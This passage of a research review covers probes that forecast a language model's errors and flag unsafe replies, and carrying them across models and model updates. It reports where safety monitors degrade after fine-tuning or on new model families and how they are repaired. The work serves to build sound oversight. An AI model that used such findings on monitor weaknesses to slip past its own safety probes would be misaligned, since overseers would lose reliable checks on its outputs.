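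GPT-OSS also seems to represent success differently from other models. A mathematics probe that Bakker and Louizos trained on other models scored 0.53 on GPT-OSS, while one trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.79.

Probes that read the model's reasoning while it is being generated can transfer well too. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a small neural network to decide when a model should give up on a problem. A network trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on OlympiadBench, a much harder set, as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse. This is good evidence that easy and hard mathematics share some signal of success, but it doesn't show that the signal is present before the reasoning starts.

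### Tests across facts, mathematics and code

Success is predictable within each of these domains, but that doesn't show that one direction predicts it in all of them. Lugoloobi and colleagues say they didn't test transfer from mathematics to code. The predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia worked to some extent on Python programming, but training it also changed the language model, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged.

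Predictors may work differently on facts and mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own hidden states were better predictors than those of other models on facts but not on mathematics. A probe trained on trivia may rely partly on whether the model has retrieved a particular fact, a cue that has no equivalent in a word problem that supplies all the necessary information.

Among reasoning tasks, probes also seem to transfer less well to and from arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes for each of 25 tasks on the other 24, using hidden states from the written reasoning. In each of two models, 587 of the 600 transfers were above chance. But in Llama 3.1 8B, transfer among logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks scored 0.62 to 0.75, while transfer to or from arithmetic scored only 0.55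 to 0.63. If the same were true at the end of the prompt, a single direction would be of some use on almost every task but weak on arithmetic.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a single predictor for all three domains in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. To predict when a model needs a tool such as a calculator or a search engine, they built 15 kinds of task in three categories: calculations, factual questions, and procedures to follow step by step, such as tracing what a piece of code will print. They trained one linear probe on all 15 kinds to predict whether the model would fail if it had to answer without tools. The probe read the hidden states of every layer at the last prompt token. On new tasks of the same kinds, its AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96 in six models.

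That is an impressive result for a forecast, but the tasks made failures easier to predict. The hard ones included arithmetic with trillions and questions about invented places, so large numbers and unfamiliar names would predict many of the failures. The probe still scored at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty, so it did more than separate hard tasks from easy ones. It could still have been detecting the kind of task, since some kinds are probably harder than others at the same level.

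A probe with access to every layer could also learn a separate cue for each category. To see whether the probe would work on new kinds of task, Sun and colleagues trained it on three of the five kinds in each category and tested it on all five. It controlled tool use nearly as well as one trained on all five. But the training data included tasks from all three categories, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe trained only on facts and calculations would work on code.

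## Using a predictor on another model through shared reference examples

A probe's weights fit only the model it was trained on. The probe can't run on hidden states of a different width, and even when the widths match, its scores are usually meaningless because two models can store the same information along different directions.

### Why equal widths are not enough

*SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, proves that the axes of a model's hidden states are arbitrary. Any rotation Q can turn every hidden state h into Qh without changing the model's output, provided that each weight matrix W that reads the hidden state becomes WQᵀ and each W that writes to it becomes QW. Because QᵀQ is the identity, a reading matrix then computes WQᵀQh = Wh, as before. But a probe w trained on the original states now computes w·Qh instead of w·h.

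The proof works only if rotation doesn't affect the model's normalisation steps. RMSNorm, a common kind, only divides a state by its overall size, which rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which depends on the axes. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one must first rewrite a LayerNorm model in an equivalent RMSNorm form.

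So two models could behave identically and still need different probes. Separately trained models start from different random weights and may differ by more than a rotation.

Bakker and Louizos moved raw probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers. On multiple-choice trivia, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.48. Individual averages ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, because a probe whose direction is wrong for the new model can still tend to rank the classes correctly, or in reverse, by accident.

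### Describing a state by its angles to known examples

Rotating all the states together leaves the angle between any two of them unchanged. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, used this to compare separately trained networks. They chose a set of inputs, called anchors, ran them through both networks, and described every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor. The resulting list, the input's relative representation, has one number per anchor regardless of the network's width.

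In a two-dimensional example, a state at (1, 0) makes an angle of 90 degrees with an anchor at (0, 1) and 45 degrees with an anchor at (1, 1). If a second model used different axes, so that all three points were rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise, the state would move to (0, 1) and the anchors to (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), but the angles would stay the same. A probe on the two angles would therefore give the state the same score in both models, while a probe on the raw first coordinate would score it 1 in the first model and 0 in the second.

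Reflecting or rescaling the points also preserves the angles, but shifting them does not. Adding (10, 0) to the three original points shrinks both angles to less than 6 degrees. Moschella and colleagues assumed that separately trained networks differ only in ways that preserve angles, and noted that many networks centre their states, which limits shifts.

Their results suggest that the assumption is often close enough to true for the method to work. They compared FastText and Word2Vec word vectors using 300 anchor words. In the raw coordinates, a word's vector in one set didn't help find the same word in the other. After conversion to relative representations, the closest match was usually the word itself. They also trained text classifiers on one language encoder's output and applied them to another's. For sorting questions by type, the average F1 score was 0.21 with raw coordinates and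 0.76 with relative ones, compared with 0.88 when the encoder stayed the same.

These classifiers predict a property of the text, so the correct label is the same whichever encoder processes it. Transferring a predictor of a model's own errors requires the two models to have more in common than transferring these classifiers does.

### Whether different models share a geometry

Relative representations are useful only if different models place the same inputs in roughly similar arrangements. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision and language models get larger, the distances between examples in their representations become more alike. They proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical representation of the world.

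Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of this trend comes from how researchers measure similarity. Some measures give wide networks a positive score even when their states are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every pair of layers and report the best match, which raises the scores of deep networks because they have more pairs to compare. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which examples belonged together and measuring how high the scores went by chance.

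They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether the two models agree on each example's nearest neighbours. They concluded that models are converging on which examples are close together, but not on the distances between them.

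That could be a problem for a method that uses angles to hundreds of anchors, most of which are not close neighbours of the new example. But these comparisons were between images and their captions, and two language models that process identical text may agree more closely. Similarity can also be high enough for a probe to transfer even if it doesn't rise with ability. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement over the hypothesis to studies using different criteria for similarity.

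A high similarity score is also weak evidence of what models have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a higher average similarity between untrained networks (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612), so much of the similarity must come from the shared design. Testing whether a trained probe works in another model is more informative, because the probe can only succeed if the two models share something relevant to its task.

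### From anchors to a portable probe

Bakker and Louizos ran this test on language models. Their method has five steps.

1. Choose anchors from the training data: 300 for trivia and mathematics, and 600 for safety.
2. Run the anchors through the first model, record the hidden state of every layer at the last prompt token, and join the layers into one long vector g(a) for each anchor a. For Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
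3. Build the same kind of vector g(x) for each training example x, and compute its angle to every anchor: arccos( g(x)·g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) ).
4. Train a logistic-regression probe on the 300 or 600 angles, then freeze it.
5. Run the same anchors through the second model, compute the angles for its new examples in the same order, and apply the frozen probe.

Unlike methods that learn an adapter between models, this one needs no labelled examples or further training for the second model. Joining the states from all the layers also avoids having to match layers between the models. However, the layers aren't weighted equally, because the researchers joined the states without rescaling them. A layer whose states have ten times the magnitude of another's can have a hundred times as much influence on the cosine. Probes that used a single layer at a matching depth did about as well overall.

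Representing each example by its angles to a few hundred anchors reduced performance only slightly when the predictor was tested on the model it was trained on. On mathematics it improved performance, raising AUROC from 0.779 for a standard probe to 0.818. Varying the number of anchors between 100 and 400 made little difference on most of the trivia sets.

The studies used three kinds of task, and the probes read a different position in each.

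- In trivia, the model had to choose between two or four options. The probe read the prompt-final state and predicted which option was correct.
- In safety monitoring, the model wrote a reply to a prompt from BeaverTails or Toxic-chat, two collections that include harmful requests. The probe used angles averaged over the tokens of the reply and predicted whether another model, Llama Guard, would label it unsafe.
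- In mathematics, the probe predicted whether a solution to a MATH problem would be correct from its first 128 tokens, as described earlier.

The researchers used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in the trivia and safety tests, and four with 4 to 12 billion in the mathematics tests. Each model was in turn the target, the new model on which they tested another model's probe. They chose the probe that transferred best among the remaining models, without using any labels from the target.

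### Results by task

The table shows AUROC averaged over the target models. Retention here is the transferred probe's AUROC minus a baseline of 0.5, divided by the same difference for an anchored probe trained on the target itself. For MATH, this is (0.780 − 0.5) / (0.818 − 0.5) = 0.280 / 0.318, or 88%.

| Task | Anchored probe trained on the target | Anchored probe from another model | Retention |
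|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 0.841 | 0.769 | 79% |
| MMLU, two options | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| MMLU, four options | 0.948 | 0.943 | 99% |
| SciQ, two options | 0.994 | 0.993 | 100% |
| SciQ, four options | 0.986 | 0.980 | 99% |
| BeaverTails replies | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat replies | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| MATH, after 128 tokens | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

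These scores are strong evidence that separately trained models arrange some task-relevant information in similar ways. Between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, raw probes averaged 0.48 on trivia and anchored probes averaged 0.94. These averages include easier tests in which the probe predicted the option the model would choose. In the tests where it predicted the correct option, raw probes averaged 0.44 and anchored probes 0.89.

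The headline figure of at least 85% retention depends on choosing a good source model. Averaged over all available sources, retention was 76% for safety and 79% for MATH. The choice mattered most in safety monitoring, where probes trained on Mistral 7B averaged 0.664 on other models and those trained on Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.876. Transfer was only slightly better between models from the same family.

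AUROC also makes the safety results look better than they would be in use. With the threshold set so that 10% of safe replies trigger an alarm, a probe trained on the target caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails replies, and a transferred probe caught 63.5%. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 66% and 53%. These rates also depend on a threshold set using labelled replies from the target, which someone relying on transfer wouldn't have.

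The original threshold may not work on the target model. When Bakker and Louizos replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, its average transfer score on BeaverTails was only 0.577. Rescaling the angles to match the target's anchors raised the score to 0.765. This suggests that typical angle sizes differ between models. If all the angles grow or shift together, a linear probe would still rank examples in the same order, but it would need a new threshold.

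The researchers also tested how much of the arrangement two models share. They hid the identities of the 600 safety anchors and tried to match them between models using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random guesses. Matching worked much better within a model family than across families, where the rate was 10.3% on BeaverTails and 5.3% on Toxic-chat. These results support the idea of a shared geometry, but the agreement between two models' anchor distances barely predicted how well a probe would transfer between them (a rank correlation of 0.15), so users can't yet rely on it to predict whether a particular transfer will work.

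### Strong and weak target models

The largest loss in the table is on two-option TruthfulQA, and much of it comes from Llama 3.2 3B, which answered 55.8% of these questions correctly, little better than guessing. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 when applied to Llama, although a probe trained on Llama's own states worked well. Leaving Llama out would raise the average over all sources from 0.725 to about 0.78, still well below the 0.89 for probes trained on the target model.

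Bakker and Louizos found the same pattern when they compared three Llama models of very different sizes on two-option MMLU questions. The table shows AUROC for predicting the correct option, without selection of sources.

| Trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

A probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter one, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model itself. Training probes on small models could therefore save a lot of computing. But probes trained on the larger models were close to useless on the smallest model.

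Surprisingly, the small model's probe worked far better on the large model than on the small one, possibly because the probe detects which option the model favours. A 70-billion-parameter model usually favours the correct option, so the probe looks very accurate there, while a weak model often favours the wrong one. If a probe detected only the model's choice between two options, its AUROC for the correct option would be close to the model's accuracy, or roughly 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B on TruthfulQA.

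Two other results fit this explanation. Probes trained to predict the model's choice transferred almost perfectly, with AUROC between 0.983 and 0.999. Across 36 combinations of target model and trivia set, the target's accuracy and the average score of the probes transferred to it had a rank correlation of 0.976.

But the models' choices can't account for everything. A probe trained on the states of Llama 3.2 3B could identify the correct option, even though the model often chose the other one. The 1-billion-parameter model's own probe also found a signal that the larger models' probes missed. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the larger models may rely on distinctions that the smallest one lacks or encodes differently. An error predictor would need information about the correct answer beyond what the model's choice reveals, and in these weak models that information failed to transfer.

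### Changing the dataset as well

A user may have no labelled data from the new model or the new task. To simulate this, Bakker and Louizos changed both and kept the original anchors. Probes trained on one trivia set and applied to another set in another model averaged 0.861, almost as high as the 0.870 for anchored probes when only the dataset changed. Scores varied widely between datasets, from 0.94 to 0.99 for transfer between SciQ and MMLU, but only 0.74 to 0.77 for transfer from either of them to TruthfulQA.

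In mathematics, a probe trained on MATH and applied to GSM8K in a different model scored 0.705. When the model stayed the same, a standard probe scored 0.630 and an anchored probe scored 0.753. Using a few hundred angles instead of thousands of raw coordinates may leave less room for cues that hold only in the training set. This would fit Srey and colleagues' finding that compact summaries of generated answers transfer better.

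Safety probes transferred less evenly. When both the model and the dataset changed, they scored 0.796 from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails but 0.651 in the other direction. Toxic-chat examples were on average further from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails examples were from the Toxic-chat anchors, so poor anchor coverage may partly explain the lower score. Mixing anchors from both datasets narrowed the gap between the two directions but didn't improve the average.

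Changing the prompt wording affected transferred probes less. When the researchers removed the instruction to reply with only a letter, standard probes for the correct option lost 11.1 AUROC points and anchored probes trained on the same model lost 8.1, while the scores of transferred probes changed by about one point. Perhaps cues that depend on the exact wording had already been lost in the transfer between models.

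### The failure on GPT-OSS

Transfer failed most clearly on GPT-OSS-20B, a capable model. The selected mathematics probes from other models averaged 0.524 on it, barely better than guessing. An anchored probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored 0.787, so the model's states contained the information the probes needed.

The trivia probes, by contrast, scored 0.944 on GPT-OSS, so its states aren't always incompatible with those of other models. Bakker and Louizos point out that GPT-OSS was the only model in the mathematics tests with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parts. They couldn't separate the effect of this design from that of other differences.

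Another cause may be that the mathematics probes read a different kind of text in GPT-OSS. It ran at medium reasoning effort, so its first 128 tokens were probably private reasoning, while the other models were instruction-tuned versions that would usually have started writing out the solution. The trivia probes avoided this difference because they read the end of the prompt. If this explanation is right, a mathematics probe on the state at the end of the prompt might transfer better to GPT-OSS, though it would also have less information to use.

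Safety probes also transferred unevenly to new model families. On Toxic-chat, they scored 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 for GPT-OSS. Scores on BeaverTails were lower still, but only 1.0% to 4.8% of those models' replies were unsafe, so each test set of about 200 had very few unsafe examples.

### What these probes do not predict

None of these probes predicts errors or refusals before generation. The trivia probes do read the model's activations before it answers, but one predicts the model's choice and the other predicts the correct option, and neither forecast alone is enough to tell whether the model will be wrong. One could combine the two and predict an error whenever they disagree. That would work only if the probe for the correct option did more than track the model's choice, and the results for weak models suggest that transferred probes often don't.

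The safety probes classify a reply as safe or unsafe after the model has written it. They don't predict refusals, since a model can give a safe reply without refusing.

The mathematics probes come closest to predicting a model's coming errors, because their label is whether the model's own answer will be correct. But they need the start of the solution. At the earliest position tested, after 64 tokens, transferred probes scored 0.749 and probes trained on the target model scored 0.813. Bakker and Louizos didn't compare any of their probes with a text baseline, so a transferred probe might be detecting how hard a problem is for models in general. That is a serious possibility in mathematics, where Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own states had no consistent advantage over another model's states in predicting its success.

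## Other ways to carry a predictor between models and across model updates

Anchored probes need no labels from the new model, but they do need its hidden states on a few hundred reference examples. Other methods need more or less than this.

| Method | Needed from the new model | What the probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored probe | Hidden states for the reference examples, no labels | End of the prompt, or part of the answer |
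| Relation graph | Hidden states for the answers to be checked, no labels | Answer |
| Shared detector with adapters | Hidden states and labelled answers | Answer |
| Reader model | Text only | A second model's states as it reads the finished answer |
| Outside forecaster | A graded record of past answers | A second model's state at the end of the prompt |
| Realigned probe, after an update | Hidden states for unlabelled prompts, from the old and new versions | End of the prompt |

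### Relations between parts of the hidden states

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of false answers on one model and applied them to another. They counted an answer as truthful if it matched the reference or if the model answered that it didn't know. The detectors used hidden states from the answer tokens, either directly or after a calculation based on how parts of the states relate to each other. The table gives the range across five model pairs.

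| Input to the detector | AUROC on the new model |
|---|---|
| Raw hidden states | 0.47–0.52 |
| Relations between layers | 0.56–0.60 |
| Relations between tokens | 0.62–0.67 |
| Relations between blocks of coordinates | 0.64–0.67 |
| All three combined | 0.69–0.73 |

Two methods that need no training did about as well. Perplexity, which is higher when the model gave its own words lower probability, scored about 0.63, and semantic entropy scored about 0.75.

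For tokens, the relation between positions t and u is the distance between their hidden states, reduced the further apart the tokens are:

R(t, u) = e^(−|t − u|/τ) × ‖h_t − h_u‖

τ sets how quickly the relation fades. For each token, Deng and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the other tokens, weighted by R, then averaged the results over all tokens. The final vector is still in the model's own coordinates. If a second model had the same states along rotated axes, the distances and weights would stay the same, but the average would rotate with the axes. So the formula doesn't remove the mismatch that keeps raw probes from transferring, and it is unclear why its output transfers better. One possible explanation is that the average is shorter when the tokens' states point in different directions, and a neural network can detect that length whatever the axes.

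CHORD, the full method, learns the relations instead of fixing them by formula. It splits each hidden state into blocks of neighbouring coordinates and builds a graph with one node for every combination of selected layer, token and block. An edge between each pair of nodes records how far apart they are in layer, token and block, and how similar their contents are. An attention network passes information along the edges, combines all the nodes into one vector and outputs the probability that the answer is truthful. Each training step sets aside one source model as a stand-in for a new model and favours changes that also help on it.

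The main test used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families and seven benchmarks, including trivia, GSM8K, Python programming and calls to software tools. The researchers trained each detector on two families and tested it on the third. These are the average AUROCs:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.804 |
| CHORD without practice on held-out models | 0.727 |
| CHORD without the graph attention | 0.708 |
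| Best method that needs no training | 0.715 |
| Ordinary trained detectors | 0.50–0.52 |

CHORD came first in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead was smallest on programming, where it scored 0.734. The best method without training, InterrogateLLM, which tries to reconstruct the question from the answer, scored 0.694. Removing either of CHORD's two main components lowered its score to roughly that of InterrogateLLM, so labels from other models added little without both components.

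Ordinary detectors did better when the model stayed the same and only the benchmark changed. Trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, they averaged 0.64 to 0.68, and CHORD averaged 0.780. These detectors evidently transferred better to a new task than to a new model family, at least after training on varied tasks. No experiment changed both at once.

CHORD may still get much of its signal from the text of the answers. Admissions of ignorance count as truthful and are easy to recognise from their wording. A classifier trained only on the wording would also work on a new model without conversion, but CHORD was not compared with one.

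### A shared detector with an adapter for each model

*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) used labelled answers to learn the conversion between models. Its detector, ACT-ViT, treats the hidden states of an answer as an image, with layers as rows, tokens as columns and the numbers in each state as colours. It first shrinks this image to 8 rows and 100 columns. A separate matrix for each model, called a linear adapter, then converts the states to a common width, and a single network shared by all the models classifies the result.

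The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five datasets. For each model, they trained the shared network on the other two, froze it, and trained only a new adapter on labelled answers from the remaining model. This method beat the best single-token probe and the best probability score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain across all 15 was 2.1 AUROC points.

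That advantage comes mostly from ACT-ViT's design rather than its training on other models. The published scores average 0.847 for the frozen network with a new adapter and 0.844 for an ACT-ViT trained from scratch on the target model alone. With a full set of labels, starting from a network trained on other models therefore adds almost no accuracy. The result still shows that a linear map is enough for a detector built for other models to use a new model's states.

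Sharing could help more when labels are scarce. For Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, ACT-ViT needed about 1,000 labelled answers to beat a standard probe trained on 10,000. But the shared network's training had already included Mistral's answers to the other four datasets, so this is evidence about transfer to a new dataset, not to a new model.

The tests without new labels are also less strict than they sound. Bar-Shalom and colleagues left out one combination of model and dataset at a time, and the ACT-ViT detector beat the best probability score in 13 of 15 cases. But the training data still included the other two models' answers to the same dataset, so the detector had been trained on the task, though not on that model's answers to it.

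Reading every layer and token also requires a lot of storage. On TriviaQA, with 99,600 answers per model, *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) found that ACT-ViT had to store 106 to 122 gigabytes. That paper's own method needed about 30 gigabytes and scored 1 to 3 points lower.

### Models that read another model's text

Using one model as a reader of other models' text avoids the conversion problem, because the probe stays on the model it was trained on. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector of invented details for each of five models, then had each model read text the others had written. Each detector's AUROC on that text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. The detectors combined a linear probe with small trained adjustments to the reading model's weights.

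A reader's accuracy seems to depend partly on its own knowledge. Larger readers did better on every model's text, though they also had more trainable parameters, which may explain part of their lead. Mistakes by larger models were harder for all the readers to detect. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small reader can't confirm some of the correct facts that a large model writes. Some of the agreement could come from the labels, because one annotator, Claude with web search, labeled all the text. In a check with planted errors, it caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

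*Grounding Probes* applies the same idea to answers that must follow a source document. Its probes worked on text from six models, and leaving one of those models out of training lowered AUROC on its text by at most about 0.02. The main scores are somewhat inflated because a probe can gain by recognising which model wrote the text. GPT-4 made unsupported statements in 9% of its answers and Mistral 7B in 56%. For the best reader model, AUROC was 0.894 when all the writers' text was pooled and 0.857 when it was calculated for each writer and then averaged.

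These detectors share a signal of factual error in text across models, but neither study shows that one model can be used to predict another's mistakes before they are written. Suppose one model writes that A. A. Milne was born in 1892 and another writes 1882. A reader model that has learned the right year can score the two sentences differently without any information about which model wrote them. Before either sentence is written, the reader model has only the question as input, so its hidden state is the same whichever model is about to answer.

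*Grounding Probes* also tests the position directly. Probing the reader's state at the last token before the answer scored only 0.52, compared with 0.73 to 0.80 for probing its average state over the answer. That fits the argument, but 0.52 is suspiciously low. In the test data, the share of unsupported answers ranges from 18% to 64% across three kinds of task, so a classifier that recognised only the task would score about 0.73. The state at the end of the prompt should at least reveal the task, so the near-chance result may reflect the probe's setup more than what the state contains.

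### Forecasting another model's success from the prompt

*LLM Router* comes closest to testing whether one model's state can predict another model's success before that model answers. Nvidia researchers gave an open model questions from ten benchmarks and recorded its state at the last token of each prompt. They then trained classifiers to predict success from those states, using graded answers from eleven other models. The table shows AUROC for some of the combinations.

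| Model that reads the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.735 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.859 | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.906 | 0.876 | 0.844 | 0.798 |

These scores are high, and three of the four targets are closed models. All the readers predicted Claude Sonnet 4 most accurately and Gemini 2.5 Pro least accurately. Forecast accuracy therefore seems to depend on the target's pattern of successes and the quality of the reader, not on any special similarity between the two. That would also fit Ashuach and colleagues' finding that a model's own states have little general advantage.

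Part of the score must come from recognising the benchmark, which a text classifier can also do, but the hidden states gave better predictions. A network that combined features for all eleven targets averaged 0.856, compared with 0.804 for the best of many text-only classifiers. The margins were similar in two other groups of models.

Choosing between models is a harder test than predicting each one separately. If all models found the same questions hard, the strongest model would always be the best choice, and forecasting difficulty wouldn't improve accuracy. Sending each question to the model with the highest predicted chance of success gave 76.1% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for the best text classifier and 89.3% for a perfect choice. The forecasts therefore contain some information about individual models, although much of it could be broad, such as one model being better at programming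 and another at medicine.

A new target model still needs a graded set of its own answers, so this method doesn't carry a trained predictor from one model to another. The study also didn't test new tasks, because the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks.

*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tests transfer to new languages. It uses Qwen3-4B's prompt states to predict the success of several other models. Predictors trained on English kept some ability to rank questions in other languages, but the scores for each target model shifted by different amounts. Suppose model A has a 70% chance of answering a Swahili question and model B has a 50% chance. If the change of language lowers all of A's scores by 0.3 and leaves B's unchanged, the system will choose B, even though it still ranks A's easy and hard questions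 correctly. Recalibrating each target model's scores fixes such shifts. Training on several languages helped further because it improved the rankings.

### Probes after compression and fine-tuning

Even a user who stays with one model may have to transfer a probe, because developers keep changing the model. Quantisation stores its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Fine-tuning trains it further, often with LoRA, which adds small trained matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

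In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B at the end of the prompt, then applied them unchanged to the models after twelve kinds of update. Each test in the table combines one model, probe, update, layer and random sample of training data.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests that lost at least 0.05 | Tests that fell below 0.70 |
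|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three groups of methods | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Duan concludes that quantisation is riskier when combined with fine-tuning, but the type of training could explain the difference. The LoRA row averages over training for general instructions, safety and privacy, while the only QLoRA update was for safety.

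Losses varied at least as much between probes as between updates. The probe for personal information lost 0.05 or more in 57% of tests, the one for harmful requests in 36%, and the one Duan calls "refusal-compliance" in only 8%. Despite its name, that last probe separates XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones, whether or not the model refuses them. Probes on XSTest are not always this stable. Bakker and Louizos found that standard probes in Qwen2.5 3B lost 8 to 10 AUROC points on it after fine-tuning on refusals. Anchored probes lost much less, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly rotates the hidden states.

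The amount of further training is a poor guide to how much a predictor degrades. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning changes a model more than a small LoRA update does, yet it barely affected Tsatsos's safety probes, perhaps because those probes averaged over several prompt tokens.

Quantisation can also make a predictor perform worse. During development of *Grounding Probes*, an accidental mismatch in numerical precision between training and use lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

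A probe can also fail when the model's weights don't change. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tested methods that adapt a model by adding learned vectors to its input or its layers. A probe at the last prompt position scored 0.77 to 0.83 with the original prompt and 0.16 to 0.73 after adaptation. Adding meaningless padding of the same length lowered the scores similarly, so the drop doesn't show that the model had learned to process the task differently.

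### Repairing an outdated probe

In Duan's experiments, fine-tuning usually moved the signal instead of erasing it. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. To repair the original probe without labels, Duan ran the same prompts through both the old and new models and fitted a map A that converts each new state h into an approximation of the old one. The original probe then takes A·h as input instead of h.

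Of the 216 tests, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The criterion was lenient, requiring recovery of only half of the lost AUROC, but the actual recoveries were close to complete. For personal information, fine-tuning had lowered AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15, and the best version of the repair brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the results worse, so the repair depends on matching the two versions correctly, and it also requires keeping a copy of the old model.

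Duan found that simple facts known before an update, such as the layer and the probe's original accuracy, help predict which probes will fail. A model trained on these facts ranked the losses from an unfamiliar type of update with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for averages of past results. On an unfamiliar language model it did little better than such averages, but with only two language models in the study, it had little to learn from.

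A predictor of errors or refusals would be harder to repair than these probes. Duan's labels all describe the prompt, so a harmful request is still harmful after the update, but the update may change whether the model refuses it. If fine-tuning teaches a model to decline requests it used to answer, mapping its states back to the old model's could make the probe predict that the model will answer, as the old model would have.
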